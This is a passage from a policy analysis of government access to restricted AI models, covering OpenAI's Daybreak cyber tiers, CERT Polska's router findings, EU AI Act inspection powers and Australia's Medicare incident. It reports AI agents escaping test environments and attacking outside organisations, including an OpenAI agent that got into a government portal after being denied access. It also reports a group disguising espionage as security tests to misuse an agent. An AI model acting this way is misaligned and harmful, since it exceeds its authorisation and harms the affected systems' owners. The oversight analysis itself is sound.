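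AISI's work on the models released in November and December suggests that the reversal was real, but it is less clear that the alliance caused it. The Telegraph credits Narayan's lobbying and Narayan credits a royal summit, but both accounts favour the British government. The White House has not given an explanation. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. US agencies might have finished with the models they were worried about. The White House was also changing its approach to AI safety more broadly, and its new task force had told developers two days earlier to report security incidents.

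Even if lobbying did work, few other governments could lobby as effectively. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind, a close intelligence partnership with the United States and a king whom American executives want to meet. It still needed a minister's personal attention to recover access it had had a few weeks earlier.

Nobody has published the new terms. According to Reuters' summary of the Telegraph report, American developers can share models with Britain without getting into trouble with the administration. They would not be required to share them, and US agencies might still test them first. When Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the agreement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models. So far he has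 been right, but the US government has not said what it would do about a model that worried it more.

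## OpenAI's cyber models for European agencies, Ukraine and NATO

In May 2026, while European officials were still asking Anthropic for Mythos, OpenAI offered them GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer security requests. By November it was supplying cyber models to ENISA, to national agencies in France, Germany and Poland, to a Ukrainian ministry and to NATO. Unlike AISI, these bodies mostly wanted to find and fix flaws in software they depend on. Some have published their findings, which are the best evidence so far on whether privileged access helps allied governments defend themselves.

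### From the May offer to NATO

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who heads OpenAI for Countries, made the offer in a letter to the Commission. According to Schaefer, the Commission's AI Office, businesses and governments would get the model under an "EU Cyber Action Plan", along with security briefings from OpenAI's engineers. Osborne argued that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". LaCasse reports that he told the Commission OpenAI had also begun contacting member states, and that he wanted to reach utilities and other important infrastructure.

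The EU did not get access as soon as OpenAI offered it. Schaefer wrote on 12 May that OpenAI had already shared the model with EU authorities, but LaCasse described the talks as ongoing. Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* dates the EU's access to July, after months of approaches to OpenAI. That was still quicker than the five months ENISA waited for Mythos. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, within about a week of its release on 3 September.

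Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses OpenAI's models to protect civilian infrastructure from persistent cyber attacks. OpenAI says the aim is to find flaws and to develop and test fixes more quickly.

OpenAI announced its work with NATO on 17 November, during a NATO technology conference in Izmir. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) gives the alliance's core institutions access to the models, and in its busiest month NATO used 300 billion tokens. For comparison, AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated attack, so NATO's peak month would have covered 3,000 such attempts. The token count includes everything the models read and wrote, so it shows heavy use but doesn't measure how many flaws NATO found or fixed.

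### How Daybreak vets its users

Most of this access comes through Daybreak, which OpenAI launched in May for vetted defenders. OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity prompts. This frustrates defenders, because a request to write an exploit can look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from an engineer who wants to prove that a flaw is real. Daybreak relies less on judging each request and more on checking who is asking. Tech-Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) describes Daybreak's vetting system, Trusted Access for Cyber, as a framework based on identity and trust. At launch, GPT-5.5-Cyber required stronger verification than the standard GPT-5.5 with some of its blocks lifted.

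In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Blue and Red. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading companies' models. The Stack's *OpenAI rolls out new access levels* gives OpenAI's own figures for how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

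| Access | Main permitted uses | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special access | Ordinary work | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response, testing patches | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | Vulnerability research, confirming exploits, security testing | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference to these requests. Axios reports that Blue removes the system-level cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining refusals presumably come from the model's training. An agency with Blue can search its code for flaws, but it may need Red to prove that an attacker could exploit them.

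OpenAI did not name the tier that NATO, ENISA or Ukraine has when it announced the NATO work. CERT Polska, Poland's incident response team, wrote in *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited. Immediate update recommended* (2026) that it used GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol through a separate OpenAI programme called Government and Trust Agency Collaboration.

Unauthorised users could still get past OpenAI's identity checks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that about 2,000 organisations had approval by September. A criminal could steal the account of a staff member at any of them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* reports that OpenAI planned in August to strengthen the controls that keep unauthorised users out, so it evidently thought they could be better.

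### The Polish router flaws

CERT Polska's work is the best documented. The team looked for flaws in RouterOS, the operating system on MikroTik's network equipment, and found six. An attacker could combine two of them to take full control of a router without logging in, if the router accepted remote connections over SSH, a common protocol for managing machines.

The researchers built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines, documented how the system worked, and set rules for safe testing. An AI agent then created and restored machines, compared software versions, read technical standards and program code, and wrote scripts to confirm suspected flaws. The agent had particular success treating a protocol as a series of steps and checking what happened when a step was repeated, skipped or taken out of order. One of the six flaws, in a service that measures connection speed, let a user reach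 a stage that required logging in without doing so.

The models sped up the analysis considerably, but people still did the most laborious parts. They chose where to look, designed the laboratory, rejected false conclusions, repeated every test on a clean machine, and worked out how serious each flaw was. An agency without people who could do this work would have got much less from the same access.

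MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that they stopped the attacks it had seen. But eSecurity Planet's *MikroTik RouterOS Vulnerabilities Actively Exploited via SSH* (2026) reports that those attacks had begun by 2 September, the day before the fixes came out. CERT Polska does not explain how the attackers learned of the flaws, which they may have found independently, with or without AI. The Polish team's work came too late to protect everyone, but routers would probably have stayed exposed for longer without it.

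The benefit spread beyond Poland. On 7 September, ThaiCERT passed the warning on to Thai users in *Attacks Detected Exploiting MikroTik Router Vulnerabilities to Gain Unauthenticated System Control* (2026). They needed only the warning and the update, not access to the model.

### ENISA's findings

ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and developers have fixed all four. Clubic describes the most serious one, which was in Vulnerability-Lookup, an open-source program for tracking software flaws. The program did not check whether someone had already used a link for activating or recovering an account, so an attacker with an old link could potentially reuse it to reset the password and take over the account. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

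In November, ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's institutions, published a joint report on a larger review. They had examined 27 software projects using several frontier models, including OpenAI's, and tools such as a security plug-in for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to OpenAI, the projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential issues and confirmed 95% of them as genuine.

This is a good result for the maintainers, who rejected only about four of the reports they assessed. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used cURL project, had closed its paid scheme for reporting flaws because it received so many poor AI-generated reports. But the 95% covers only the issues that maintainers had assessed, and OpenAI's summary does not include the number still waiting. If the agencies had 100 potential issues in all, the 88 assessed would be nearly the whole set, but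 if they had 1,000, we could conclude much less from the result, especially if people sent the most convincing ones first. The summary also leaves out how many of the 84 were serious and how many flaws the models missed.

Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing programme, but only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. A count of AI findings is therefore a poor measure of how much safer anyone is. The gap does not mean that the findings were false, because some of the rest will appear in the catalogue later and others may never get an entry even if they are real.

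### Whether a public model would have done as well

To show that privileged access mattered, the agencies would need to run the same search with a model anyone can use and compare the results. Neither CERT Polska's account nor OpenAI's summary of the joint review includes this comparison. The joint review's 95% also combines the results of several models, so it cannot be attributed to OpenAI's models alone.

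Skilled users might have found many of the same flaws with a public model. ENISA (2026) wrote in July that existing models could give security experts comparable results. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament in May that companies were already repairing their software successfully with less sophisticated models. The main advantage of the first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber was that it refused fewer requests, and OpenAI did not expect it to beat the standard GPT-5.5 on every cyber test, according to Tech-Now.

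Fewer refusals can still matter a great deal. CERT Polska insisted on confirming every suspected flaw on a real system, and the standard model might have refused to write the scripts for that. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the August model, was also trained to improve at some specialised tasks. The restricted models probably saved the agencies time when confirming flaws, but the published results don't show how much, or whether the models found anything a public model would have missed.

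CERT Polska may be in a good position to compare restricted models with open-weight ones. CERT Polska (2026) described an earlier experimental system, called fuzzlab, in which AI agents supervise automated tests that feed a program unusual inputs. Fuzzlab had already found real flaws in Oracle's VirtualBox and in ModSecurity, a program that filters web traffic. The team built it so that they could swap one model for another without changing the rest of the process. They could therefore give an open-weight model and a restricted one the same software and the same budget, and count the flaws each found. ENISA and CERT-EU are building their own test platform with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and they could use it to make a similar comparison.

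### Why allied defenders might need a head start

The defensive argument starts from the expectation that attackers will soon have similar tools whatever OpenAI does. In July, ENISA expected that open-weight models might match the frontier models of the time within 9 to 12 months, and AISI estimated a shorter lag. Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026) reports that Google's researchers have already found an exploit that criminals probably built with AI to attack a previously unknown flaw. The signs of AI use included tutorial-style comments in the code and an invented severity score. The criminals had planned to use the exploit on many targets at once.

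Suppose defenders have a lead of four months, the low end of AISI's estimate. An IT provider that takes three months to install critical patches, as many in Europe do, leaves only one month for finding the flaw and writing the fix. Even a short delay in giving an ally the model would then remove much of the benefit.

This is a strong argument for early access, but the people who write the fixes are struggling to keep up. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the private mailing list for reporting security flaws in its core had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Security reports and enquiries to the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly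 70. If ENISA, France, Germany and Poland all use the same model to check the same open-source code, the fourth agency will mostly add duplicates. The case for giving each of them access is stronger for software that only one government uses, or that nobody else has examined.

Relatively few of the flaws would ever have led to an attack, either. Infosecurity Magazine cites research by the security company VulnCheck, which found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. However, defenders cannot know which flaws attackers will use, and some of the others may have escaped attack because someone fixed them first. A single combination of flaws can also do a lot of damage, as the ones in RouterOS show.

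Smaller organisations may gain the least. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) warns that tools and training won't solve all of critical infrastructure's old security problems, and that many operators need more staff who understand both hacking and the physical equipment. This suggests that having a national agency search for vulnerabilities on behalf of small utilities would do more good than giving each utility its own access, and it doesn't weaken the case for giving CERT Polska a model.

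### The same work serves attackers

An exploit used to show MikroTik a flaw in its router can also be used to break into other people's routers with the same flaw. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and build chains of exploits, so an agency with Red access has most of what it needs for an attack. At NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in 2026, participants built and ran AI agents for "cyber operations" inside Daybreak, with an emphasis on human oversight. Cyber operations can include attacks as well as defence, and several NATO members have military units that carry out both.

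A government could cause harm with the model without attacking anyone, by finding a flaw in widely used software and keeping it secret so that its intelligence service can use it later. Everyone else who runs the software, including allies, would stay exposed. ENISA has little use for a secret flaw, since it doesn't conduct espionage. The temptation is greater for a government at war, such as Ukraine's, if the flaw is in software that its enemy uses. The published accounts contain no evidence that an agency has kept secret a flaw it found with OpenAI's models, but such a secret would be hard to detect from outside.

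OpenAI can point to three protections, the first of which is its ability to log what agencies do with its models. This should help against crude misuse, such as an attempt to attack a named hospital. But no staff could read 300 billion tokens a month, so OpenAI would have to rely largely on automated monitoring. That monitoring would have to distinguish honest security tests from attacks disguised as tests. A Chinese state-sponsored group used this disguise in 2025 to get Anthropic's coding agent to carry out espionage. The logs also cover only what agencies do with the models, so they may show that an agency confirmed a flaw, but not whether it then told the manufacturer or its own spies.

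The second protection is a duty to disclose flaws. Since 11 September 2026 the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively using, according to Help Net Security, but they can't report a flaw that an agency keeps to itself. OpenAI could write such a duty into its contracts with agencies. Outsiders could then check the flaws that agencies published, as they can with the ten from ENISA and CERT Polska, but they couldn't check whether agencies had withheld others.

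The third is that Daybreak allows only "authorized" work. The term is fairly clear for a private tester, who either has the system owner's permission or does not. It is less clear for a government, which can pass a law authorising its own agencies to break into foreign networks. OpenAI would need to define authorisation as the system owner's consent and then ask a security agency for proof of it.

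Only OpenAI could check much of this. It could count the flaws that agencies confirmed with its models, ask after an agreed period whether the manufacturers had heard about them, and publish the totals. The totals would be better evidence than a promise, although agencies might object that the count would reveal too much about their work, and an agency that wanted to cheat could confirm its flaws with another tool.

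The risk also depends on the recipient. A civilian agency that publishes its findings, as CERT Polska does, deserves broader access than a body that shares its staff or networks with an intelligence service. OpenAI could offer the second kind the Blue tier but withhold the tools for building exploits. A determined intelligence service will probably get similar tools from open-weight models soon, so the extra risk from OpenAI's help comes mostly from a head start of some months. The benefit to defenders also comes largely from such a head start, so OpenAI should be consistent about how much a head start matters when it weighs the risk against the benefit.

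### What OpenAI gains

OpenAI had commercial reasons to be generous while Anthropic was hard to reach. Months before the NATO announcement, UNN's *OpenAI considers NATO contract for AI deployment* relayed a Reuters report that the company was considering a contract for the alliance's unclassified networks. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services around the world. The Next Web observes that the offer lowers the cost of defence for organisations with no security budget, but also installs OpenAI's models in the systems behind water treatment and regional banking. Customers who build their routines around one company's models may find it expensive to switch when the subsidy ends.

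OpenAI's help was useful even if it was self-interested, because the MikroTik flaws were real and the fixes work. NATO seems alert to the danger. Dylan Browne, who heads the NCIA, said tracking usage would help it "evaluate competing solutions" and make informed purchases, according to Help Net Security's *NATO’s AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026). ENISA has models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives it some bargaining power with each.

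A second supplier offers less protection against the US government, which could cut off both. Vincent Strubel, the head of France's cyber agency ANSSI, told Clubic in June that French certification of cloud services reduces some risks of a "kill switch", but cannot guarantee access to a technology if a government blocks its export. He wanted national or European alternatives, but saw no sense in pursuing self-sufficiency. ANSSI still uses OpenAI's models, as do other agencies, which is reasonable for now as long as it can do its essential work without them.

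OpenAI was courting its own regulator. The AI Office, among the first bodies offered GPT-5.5-Cyber, gained enforcement powers over OpenAI in August. In May the Commission's spokesman publicly welcomed the company's engagement, while pressing Anthropic for access. There is no report that the Commission has gone easier on OpenAI since, and the agency that uses the models, ENISA, is separate from the office that supervises the company. But if the Commission relies on OpenAI to protect its own institutions, it has more to lose from a quarrel with the company. The Commission could reduce that risk by paying normal prices and by keeping anyone who negotiates ENISA's access out of enforcement decisions. OpenAI could promise in writing that a fine or an investigation would not affect the agencies' access.

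## Access as a legal power under the EU AI Act

AISI and ENISA could use restricted American models only when a developer invited them. The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act through its AI Office, has a stronger position on paper because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to order a developer to open a model for inspection and fine it for refusing. In May, before this power took effect, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* described EU regulators as dependent on whatever access companies volunteered.

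However, the power covers only models that a developer has put on the EU market, and a restricted model may not be one of them.

### What the Commission can demand

The Act's duties fall on "providers", which Article 3 defines as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, for payment or free of charge. Providers can be based anywhere, so Anthropic and OpenAI count as soon as they offer a model in the EU. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

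Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission's powers over these companies are meant to escalate. Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, plus any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

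Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission may then request access through an API "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to test the model. The article doesn't mention model weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" includes a copy of them, but would struggle to explain why it needed one when it could test the model on the developer's servers.

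Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. It can also demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. If the Commission wants to make a dangerous model safer without taking it off the market, it may therefore have to inspect the model first. The provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

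Article 78 obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to secure the data it collects. The Commission may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete data it no longer needs.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses access for an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be safe. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

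None of these powers lets the EU use a model for its own work. The Commission can use Article 92 to find out whether a model is dangerous, but not to have ENISA scan a ministry's code with the model.

### The first requests

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes informal talks with developers as its preferred first step, even after August. It had already been talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models attacked outside organisations during tests. The Indian Express reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before making the incidents public.

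The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a spokesman had confirmed them on 26 August. In one set, the Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring after release. In the other, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers received no security requests because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

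The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but by mid-October the press had identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. The AI Office wanted to know, among other things, whether the companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of.

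On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she explained that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing. If so, even companies that honestly try to meet their legal duty to report will miss some incidents.

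The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, people familiar with the matter said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson saying in response that the Commission had "only sent requests for information", so it had not yet used its power to demand access to a model.

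That may have been the right choice for these incidents. KultureGeek reports that Anthropic's models reached the internet because Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had misconfigured the test environment. With API access, the AI Office could see how a model behaves once it gets out, but it would need logs, contracts and network settings to see why the model could get out.

### Whether the power reaches a withheld model

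A developer places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before that point. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, also exempts a model that its developer uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but models used only for research, development and prototyping do not count as general-purpose models under the Act until the developer places them on the market.

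The Commission could read the sentence on systemic risk as covering powerful models that nobody in Europe can buy. A developer would reply that the "relevant" obligations are those for models on the market, and that a recital can help interpret a law but cannot extend it. The developer has the better argument if the model has no connection with any product sold in Europe, but a weaker one if the developer uses the model internally to run a service for European customers.

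Three versions of the Mythos case show how much depends on the facts.

Suppose first that Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to American firms and sells nothing in Europe that is built on the same model. The exception for internal use doesn't apply, because Anthropic has customers, but the Commission probably has no power over the model because those customers are not in the EU market. Mythos Preview was close to this position in April. The case is less clear if an American bank lets its engineers in Frankfurt use the model. The Commission could argue that Anthropic had supplied it for use in the EU, and Anthropic could answer that its customer was the bank in New York.

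Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to ENISA in September. Supplying a single EU agency could meet the definition, which has no minimum number of users and doesn't require payment. Anthropic could argue that ENISA was only testing the model and that the supply was not commercial. But Project Glasswing is part of Anthropic's business, and ENISA needs the model to find flaws in real software, which looks more like ordinary use than a trial. The Commission probably has the stronger case, though no court has decided the point. The result would be different for a purely military recipient because the Act excludes military uses, as the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe.

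The third version is the most important, because it describes how Anthropic has sold its models since June. Fable 5 is on sale in Europe and has the same underlying model as Mythos 5. Article 92 gives access to the "model", and the classifiers are separate systems around it. The Commission could therefore ask to test the model with the classifiers off and get much the same thing as Mythos 5. Its 2025 guidelines support this reading, since they treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model.

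Testing Fable 5 with its safeguards on would make for a poor inspection. Claude Opus 4.8 answers whatever the classifiers block, so evaluators would be testing the wrong model for those requests. They also need to know what Fable 5 could do if someone jailbroke it. Anthropic could object that the Commission should test the version Europeans buy, which has the safeguards on, and this is a fair point about the risk to the public.

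If the Commission is right, it probably could not have demanded access to Mythos Preview in April. But because Fable 5.1 uses the same model as Mythos 5.1, it could probably demand access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic gave to neither ENISA nor AISI. This power probably begins only at release. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, but the research exclusion seems to prevent it from testing the model at that stage. AISI often gets access before release, though it has no legal right to it.

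### The dispute over models in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. Some say it applies only to models on the market, so a model that misbehaves in a developer's own test is outside it. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they start to apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

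This is hard to reconcile with the definition. A model that breaks into a company has affected it, but the model's developer has not supplied the company with anything. The exclusion for research doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that an escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one. But the Act uses "testing in real-world conditions" to mean planned trials, so this reading would also be strained.

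The Commission has a better argument if the developer was already selling the model in Europe when the incident happened, because the exclusion covers only testing before release. Article 55 also obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents under this article as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A developer could still reply that its duties for a model on sale do not cover tests of the next one. The planned proceedings may settle this, but an appeal to the Court of Justice could take years, during which developers would release and replace several generations of models.

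### Why a regulator would need to look for itself

The argument from regulatory authority is that a government cannot responsibly enforce safety rules if it must take a company's word that its product is safe. Food inspectors, for example, do not rely only on a restaurant's description of its kitchen. European voters can hold the Commission and their governments to account for the AI Act's failures, but they cannot hold Anthropic or OpenAI to account in the same way.

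AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra were less favourable than OpenAI's, which suggests that a regulator relying only on a developer's figures can miss things it would find by testing the model itself. Virkkunen's remark about learning of incidents from the press supports the same conclusion.

This argument rests on the developer's decision to sell in Europe, not on an alliance with the United States or the quality of a government's testers. A company that wants European customers can reasonably be expected to accept European inspectors. The argument therefore gives the Commission no claim to access a model that is truly absent from Europe, or to see one before American agencies do.

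A right to inspect is also of little use without people who can carry out inspections. According to a headline in Agence Europe, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Even AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, needed months to build its hardest cyber range. Fortune (2026) reported that the EU was expanding the AI Office in July. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but they must meet the Act's criteria, including independence from providers, and many of the best evaluators work closely with the companies they test.

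### Trade secrets and the regulator's own security

A developer's source code may reveal how it trains and runs its models, which would be very valuable to a competitor. The Commission has a conflict of interest in holding this information because it is also trying to build up European rivals to the American companies. Article 78 forbids the Commission to pass the information on, but a developer would find it hard to prove that the Commission was the source of a leak.

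Secrecy does not justify refusing all access, though. OpenAI agreed in November to let four private evaluators see source code and training data, so it evidently thinks outsiders can handle them safely. Unlike with the Commission, OpenAI chose those evaluators and agreed terms with them. The Commission could address much of the concern by using an API wherever possible, and by reading any source code on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

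Security is a more serious worry if the AI Office asks for a model with its safeguards off. When Politico asked in May how the Commission would protect its access, its spokesman promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder. AISI's accident in July shows that an experienced tester can let a model onto the internet by mistake. The Commission has to adopt detailed arrangements for evaluations anyway, and before its first one it should publish rules on who may use the model, what network it runs on and who watches it.

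### Orders from two governments

The Commission could demand access to an American developer's model while the US government forbids it. This did not happen in June, because Commerce lifted its licence requirement a month before the Commission's powers took effect. Even if the requirement had lasted longer, the Commission would have had little to inspect, because a ban on all foreign users would have prevented anyone in Europe from using the models.

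A narrower US order would cause more trouble. Suppose the US government lets Anthropic sell Fable in Europe but requires a licence before any foreign official can use the same model without its classifiers. The Commission then demands that version under Article 92. If Anthropic complies without a licence, it risks American penalties, and if it refuses, it risks a fine of up to 3% of its turnover.

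The Act doesn't clearly excuse Anthropic. The Commission can fine companies for intentional or negligent failures, and Anthropic's refusal would be intentional, though the company could argue that it had no lawful choice. The Commission would have to consider whether a fine was proportionate, and the Court of Justice could cancel it. The Commission could instead ask Anthropic to withdraw Fable from Europe, but European customers would then lose the model because of an American decision.

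US export law provides much weaker grounds for restricting API access than source code, so the Commission could avoid some disputes by asking for API access first. An informal request from the US government, like the one the White House made in September about AISI, would give the developer no legal excuse for refusing the Commission, so it would have to choose between being fined in Europe and displeasing its own government.

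Politics may restrain the Commission more than the law does. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reports that the planned proceedings could add to the tension. The EU also relies on negotiated access to American models for its cyber defence, as Bertuzzi noted in July. If the Commission pressed a demand that the US government opposed, ENISA might lose access to a model it was using to find flaws.

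### The incentive to stay out of Europe

If selling a model in the EU exposes it to inspection, some developers may decide not to sell it there. This is unlikely for a mass-market product, because European revenue would far exceed the cost of giving evaluators an API account. It is more plausible for a restricted model with few European users. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* quotes Virkkunen as saying that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. If a developer followed that advice, her office would be unable to inspect the model.

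Developers have the strongest incentive to refuse access where the EU most wants it. By giving Mythos to ENISA, Anthropic may have brought the model under the AI Office's powers, and a more cautious developer might refuse for that reason alone. The Commission could remove this deterrent by saying in its guidelines that supplying a model to a public agency for defensive work does not, by itself, place it on the market. The Commission would lose some authority over models that only such agencies use, but it would keep its authority over a model that the developer also sells to the European public under another name.

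## Australia's late warning of a breach by an OpenAI agent

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using software tools) opened non-public files on a website belonging to Services Australia, the government agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. OpenAI found out in August but did not tell the agency until 10 September. When the breach happened, Australia had no law requiring developers to report serious incidents, as the EU's AI Act does. Australia's grievance differed from the EU's and Britain's because it wanted to know what had happened on its own server.

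### Eighty-four days without notice

According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI had asked the agent to find information about public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It first tried another health agency's site without success, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for researchers. When the agent was denied some information on the portal, it got in anyway. It saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Australian ministers described the impact as minor.

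TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery of the breach to 11 August. Much of the rest of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises these documents.

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June to 11 August | 54 | Nobody |
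| 11 August to 10 September | 30 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | OpenAI and, once staff had read the email, Services Australia |
| 15 to 23 September | 8 | A growing circle of officials and ministers, but not the public |

OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. Its email reached Services Australia at 2.42am, in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September. Four days later the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced it in New York. He complained about OpenAI's delay, but Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's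 own systems had missed the intrusion.

Australia had been in contact with OpenAI. In early September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) describes the trip as an effort to discuss collaboration on frontier models. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach about three weeks before the meeting, though Altman may not have known about it.

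### What OpenAI conceded, and what has come out since

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response was "not good enough" and that it should have told those affected much sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to give notice with partial information, and to make sure that several parts of a government received it.

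He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. This was probably his most important concession, because it means the victim depended on the company even to learn of the breach.

Most of what has emerged since then comes from the government, which ran its own rapid review and on 10 November accepted all 18 recommendations. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders cannot see what the reviewers concluded about OpenAI's month of silence or the government's failure to detect the agent. The tabled documents do show that the warning took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office.

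It is still unclear whether OpenAI broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the Australian Federal Police told the parliamentary inquiry it had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government plans a regulator that can fine AI companies. It also plans standards that would require companies to notify the government rapidly of incidents and let independent evaluators examine their models. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027.

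### Access to a model and information about an incident

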